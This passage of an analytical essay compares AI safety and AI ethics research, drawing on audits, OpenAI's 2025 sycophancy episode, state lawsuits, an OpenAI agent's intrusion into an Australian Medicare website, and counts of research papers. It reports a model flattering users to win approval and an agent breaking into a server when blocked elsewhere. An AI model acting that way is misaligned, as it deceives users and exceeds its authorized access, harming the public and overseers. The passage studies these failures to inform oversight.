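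An auditor of a newer model needs questions hard enough to reveal differences between users. With no description of the user, GPT-4 answered about 96% of the science questions and 81% of the misconceptions questions correctly. In the main experiment on education and English, it did significantly worse on the misconceptions questions for users with little education or limited English, but its losses on the science questions were not significant. A further experiment found a small but significant gap on the science questions, with accuracy falling to 93–94% for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. A stronger model might score nearly 100% for everyone on both tests and still give some users worse help with a tax appeal. High accuracy with no user description doesn't prove equal treatment either. Claude's science score was then almost the same as GPT-4's, but its accuracy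 fell sharply for less educated users from Iran.

### The update that users liked

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter users, is the clearest real case for the argument from optimization pressure. OpenAI believes that its changes, including a new signal from users' clicks, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The company also saw cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that this happened in general. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first post on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

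Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, but this update harmed people who were using the chatbot as intended.

The argument from optimization pressure was a reason to look for this beforehand, and it is also a reason to doubt the A/B test. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had just become part of the training signal. If training has taught the model to get thumbs-up clicks without helping people, a test that counts clicks will make the model look better. The expert testers who found the model slightly off were a more independent check, because the training had not optimized for their opinion.

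The failure was also unusually easy to notice. OpenAI knew something was wrong and changed the model's instructions within two days of finishing the rollout. If the update had flattered only a small minority, as the chatbot did in the experiment with simulated gameable users, OpenAI might well have found nothing in two days of monitoring. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A harm affecting one in 100,000 of them would reach 5,000 people, but a small A/B test could easily miss it.

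Structural disadvantage would have been a different reason for concern about the update. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had not fully seen how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone who can't afford a therapist has more reason to do this and fewer people to contradict a bad answer. The update therefore plausibly did more damage to poorer users, but OpenAI's account doesn't break down the effects by income, education or any other measure of social position.

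### The state lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes the complaints. The states allege that the company presented its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

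The courts have not yet decided whether these allegations are true. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that no system can be perfect. In August, it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

If the claim about dependence is right, the problem could have been predicted from the argument about optimization pressure. A company that trains or selects models for engagement will tend to get models that do whatever keeps people talking, which may include validating a delusion. The states describe a deliberate choice, but the optimization argument doesn't require one. OpenAI says its GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic than it intended. A court might reasonably treat a company that wanted dependence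 differently from one that failed to notice it, though the effect on a user could be the same.

The argument from structural disadvantage applies only partly to children. They have fewer options and less power than adults, and they depend on others for protection. But everyone is a child at some point, so childhood alone doesn't put a lasting social group at a disadvantage. The argument applies more clearly to children whose parents have no time to supervise them or whose schools have no counsellor. Finding out whether these children suffer more of the alleged harms would require data about their families as well as their conversations.

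The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. The eight states coordinated their suits, share the same lawyers, and use long identical passages, so the suits are closer to one body of evidence that eight courts will examine. A state could also win without establishing how often ChatGPT harms people or whether training on approval was the cause, because the main legal question is whether OpenAI's claims about safety were misleading.

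### An agent in a Medicare portal

The state lawsuits also cover AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests them. One of these agents had broken into an Australian government website four months earlier. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

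OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. There it found a way, without a password, to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent read parts of the site's internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

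The sequence resembles Yudkowsky's story of the nearest unblocked strategy, because after an obstacle removed one option, the agent moved to a similar one that was still open. A human researcher who failed at one agency would also try another, but most would not break in. The optimization argument is a reason for developers to expect this behavior from a capable agent. The instruction to research medical spending did not list every website the agent should leave alone, and nobody could have written such a list.

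Developers can't tell from a record of the agent's actions why it broke in. Earlier training might have rewarded it for getting past obstacles in other tasks, in which case developers should change the training score. Or it may have tried whatever seemed likely to work, with no safeguards to stop it, in which case restricting its access to the internet might achieve more.

OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. A small random sample of those runs would almost certainly have missed it, so an investigator would do better to search for signs of an intrusion, such as commands sent to outside servers.

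The argument from structural disadvantage would have given little reason to watch this website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said nobody believed it had accessed personal information. If it had taken medical records, some patients, such as those who could lose a job over an illness, would have had more to lose than others.

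### Why reports of harm can mislead

Audits are better than case reports at establishing some kinds of cause. Hofmann and colleagues changed only the dialect of a text in their matched tests, so the dialect must have caused the difference in the answers. They couldn't establish how the model came to respond that way. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that outsiders can only guess at the mechanism without an algorithm's training data, objective and prediction method. Even OpenAI, which had all of these for GPT-4o, could offer only an early assessment, because it had changed several things at once. To separate their effects, it would have had to train versions of the model that each left out one change.

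After an individual tragedy, a transcript may show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but it can't show whether the person would still have come to harm if they had talked to a friend or read a website instead. Courts can still judge an individual case by weighing medical records and testimony. But that judgement would not give researchers a rate of harm, because they would also need to know how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm.

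Case reports also leave out people who never complain, and those people may differ from the ones who do. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them from a disadvantaged group. It gives seriously wrong advice to 10% of the group and 2% of everyone else. Members of the group rarely know where to complain, so they report 1% of these failures, while other users report 10%. The group then experiences 10,000 of the 28,000 failures but files only 100 of the 1,900 reports.

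| | Disadvantaged group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Failures | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Reports | 100 | 1,800 |
| Reports per 1,000 users | 1 | 2 |

Anyone who relied on the reports would conclude that the failure is half as common in the disadvantaged group, when it is five times as common. A well-known lawsuit or a support group can distort the figures in the other direction by leading one kind of victim to come forward.

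Failures that optimization produces can also go unreported because the user may like them. Someone who clicks thumbs up on a harmful answer is unlikely to complain about it, at least until the harm becomes obvious. An agent's victim may not know that anything has happened. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, began investigating the June breach in September, after OpenAI emailed the agency's address for security tips from the public. Staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours.

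## What safety and fairness researchers study in practice

If the people harmed by a failure don't report it, it usually goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it. Researchers do much of that looking, so it matters whether they study the failures that their own fields call important. Several groups have tried to find out by counting papers. Most of them compare AI safety, which includes alignment research, with AI ethics, which includes fairness research.

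### A count of 69,290 papers

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three ethics. The researchers used one language model to pick out papers that might be about safety or ethics. They used a second to analyze those abstracts more closely and record, among other things, whether they mention harm to people and which groups they name. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

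The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), slightly more than ethics. Advocates of safety research often justify it by pointing to catastrophes, such as a model that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Almost three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training.

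This contrast is less damning than it looks. Silva and Oduro counted each paper under one main topic, so a paper that attacks a model to see whether it will give weapons instructions probably counts as red-teaming. Interpretability might one day help expose a deceptive model. Their list of 19 safety topics has no entry for reward hacking, so we can't tell from their count how much research tests the argument from optimization pressure.

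The two fields differ more clearly in whom they mention and what evidence they use.

| Share of papers | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Include a study of human participants | 1% | 11% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The 11% in the first row partly reflects a coding rule. An abstract that mentions only catastrophic risk, or only "harmful content" in general, doesn't count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction could be left out. The rows on evidence don't have this problem. They point to a weakness, because the argument from optimization pressure depends partly on whether real users reward harmful answers, and tests on models alone can't settle that.

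Only eight of the safety papers mention race, six of them just as an attribute in a data set, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro explain this with an idea from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as representative of all humans. In their view, safety researchers do the same when they label harms "catastrophes" or "bias" according to who suffers rather than how severe the harm is.

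A count of papers can't confirm that explanation, because it measures only which topics researchers study. An author who thinks racism is as serious as extinction, but leaves it to colleagues in another field, may write the same abstract as an author who doesn't care. The count also doesn't show whether either field's argument is sound, since mentioning race wouldn't make a paper on how a training algorithm finds loopholes any more correct.

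Some of the papers that Silva and Oduro found give better reason for concern. Several teams have reported that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. These teams presented their results as ethics research rather than safety research, so a developer who follows only the safety literature could easily miss that a safeguard is hurting people.

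### How much depends on the definitions

Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because it resembles the one in leading AI companies' policies. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in language models usually counts as ethics. They acknowledge that race is nearly absent from safety papers partly because of this definition.

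They offer three measures that they say avoid the problem. The first, how often safety papers mention race, plainly doesn't, since it depends on which papers count as safety. The other two are more convincing. Only three of the 254 papers in either field that focus on race describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. The three ethics conferences published 55% of those 254 papers, though they published only 2.5% of all the papers. The machine learning conferences published 76% of all the papers but only 12% of those on race.

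A comparison with an earlier study shows how much the definition of safety matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that includes work on making models robust. Of the 1,882 papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27% as safety. They put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning, and almost 10% under ethics. The two teams agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as ethics.

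Silva and Oduro also checked their labels by having a model from a different company recode a sample. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentions harm to people, and almost always on whether it names Black communities. One of the researchers then read the 124 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 73% of the disputes. The least reliable label was whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. The check would have missed errors that both models made.

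The models were given only titles and abstracts, so they missed any discussion of race further into a paper. Silva and Oduro also excluded preprints and blog posts, where safety researchers often release new work, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). So 28 is probably a poor guide to how much work exists on topics such as scheming.

### How ethics papers treat marginalized groups

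A paper can mention harm to people in a single sentence, so the 78% figure doesn't necessarily mean that ethics researchers study what they say is important. For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) read the abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion of 526 papers from the two main ethics conferences between 2018 and 2021. Two people independently coded 91% of the papers. They found that 40% of the papers didn't mention unequal effects on people, and another 31% mentioned them only weakly. They called the field's treatment of marginalized groups "shallow".

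Many of the papers used the data on COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, to test a fairer formula. Birhane and colleagues object that most of these papers ignore why police and courts treat some people as more likely to offend. The argument from structural disadvantage depends on that history. Some abstract work is still useful, because the dispute over COMPAS depends on arithmetic that would be the same for any two groups, and a court choosing between fairness measures needs to understand that arithmetic.

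The field was improving. Papers that didn't mention unequal effects fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while those that dealt with them substantially rose from 12% to 37%. Silva and Oduro's more recent figures suggest that some of the vagueness remains. More than half of the papers on race (137 of 254) refer only to racial or ethnic minorities in general, and 77 of the 4,226 ethics papers name Black communities. (The researcher who checked the labels found a few that the model had missed, so the true number is probably a little higher.)

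Ethics research also covers more than the argument from structural disadvantage. Fairness and discrimination account for 42% of the ethics papers, and privacy for 23%. Only 94 papers were mainly about involving communities in design, and 70 about contesting a decision or getting redress, together less than 4% of the ethics papers. One might expect more research on both if disadvantaged people ought to have a say in how systems treat them and a way to appeal.

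### Who works with whom

Few researchers collaborate across the two fields. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they randomly assigned the safety and ethics labels within the same network.

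The headline figure exaggerates a real separation between the fields. Just over half of the authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both. Roytburg and Miller also emphasize that a few people connect the fields, since the top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. With random labels the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from how scientists generally collaborate. Co-authorship also doesn't measure whether researchers read one another's work.

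Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 1,775 ethics papers from the two main ethics conferences with that of 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers, while problems such as tampering with reward signals, or models that misreport their own reasoning, came up mostly in the safety papers. Both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and ways to learn what people value.

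Some problems appear in both fields under different names. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy among the risks in the safety papers and emotional over-reliance on AI among those in the ethics papers. A chatbot that flatters lonely users could involve both. A safety researcher might ask how training produced the flattery, and an ethics researcher might ask who came to depend on the chatbot and what other help they had.

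Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged" from the other field. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the disagreement, but they measured it by having a language model rate how far each paper discusses the other field's positions and combines the two fields' ideas. A technical paper with no reason to do either would score as low as one whose authors were avoiding the subject. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers do refer to the other field, usually in passing.

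Only 32 papers reject the other field's framing outright, and ethics papers do so about four times as often as safety papers (1.5% against 0.3%). The results for these small categories are also uncertain. The researchers' own ratings at first agreed only modestly with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings, so it is a weaker check than fully independent ratings would provide.

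### Whether talk of catastrophe displaces present harm

Much of the hostility comes from what Roytburg and Miller call the *distraction argument*. According to this argument, devoting limited money, talent and attention to unlikely catastrophes takes them away from harms that marginalized people already suffer, and justice for those people has to wait until researchers have dealt with speculative risks. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar warning from Britain's House of Lords that fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

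*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that only present harms matter, but it doesn't help a funder with one grant to give choose between the two.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the fullest reply from the safety side. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in AI development.) They break the distraction argument down into four claims about the effects of talking about extinction:

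1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It helps companies turn public discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

They then ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. Investment did rise, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, usually by playing down risks. Companies still respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did when it took an image generator offline over inaccurate and biased pictures.

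On the fourth claim, their main example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk but signed several about deepfakes and other fake content. That example is now out of date, because in 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI (the most capable models), and New York's governor signed a similar one. Silva and Oduro cite both laws as signs that policy has moved away from present harms. But a law about one risk doesn't prove that legislators neglected another, so these cases can't settle the question for either side.

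Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they concede there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove bias from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides direct evidence about public opinion from three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In the first experiment, the headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly raised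 their rating of its capability to cause immediate harm.

In the second experiment, by contrast, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment. Overall, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

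*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, but notes that they do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years, and the public doesn't allocate research grants.

Silva and Oduro's counts provide some evidence about whether safety research displaces ethics research. While safety papers multiplied, ethics papers rose from 318 a year to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5–7% of the total. Papers on race kept a steady share of ethics research. If safety had been displacing ethics at these conferences, the share of ethics papers should have fallen, though nobody can tell from these figures whether it would have been higher without the growth in safety. The conferences also nearly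 tripled the number of papers they accepted each year, which left room for both fields, whereas a company with a fixed research budget may have to choose between them.

Another reply is that work on present harms may make catastrophe less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI systems could worsen other existential risks. If so, some spending would serve both aims. But this is a reason to prioritize only the present harms that threaten everyone's future, whereas the argument from structural disadvantage also covers harms confined to a small group.

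### What company safety frameworks leave out

The choice affects the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe what the company must do when a model reaches one. According to Silva and Oduro, the frameworks mostly cover the same three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. Most have no threshold for racial or other discrimination, so a model could work much worse for Black users in housing or employment without triggering any safeguard.

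They name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review it. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

A company without such a clause might still test for discrimination under another policy. A capability threshold makes sense for weapons, because a model can't help someone build one until it knows enough. But a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, which is a reason to write a different kind of rule for discrimination rather than omit it. A useful threshold would have to measure the gap between groups or the number of people affected.

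Silva and Oduro also believe that the frameworks influence research, because companies build the tests their frameworks require, and those tests affect which work gets funded and published. This is plausible, but their count of papers doesn't show whether it is true.

Of the three usual dangers, only loss of control clearly fits the argument from optimization pressure, since a capable agent may find a way around its safeguards. Weapons and cyberattacks are included largely because people could misuse a model to do enormous damage, whether or not training rewarded anything harmful. A chatbot that learned to win approval by encouraging 2% of its users to take drugs wouldn't reach any of the three thresholds. Cohere's category of harm in ordinary use could cover both that chatbot and one that discriminates.
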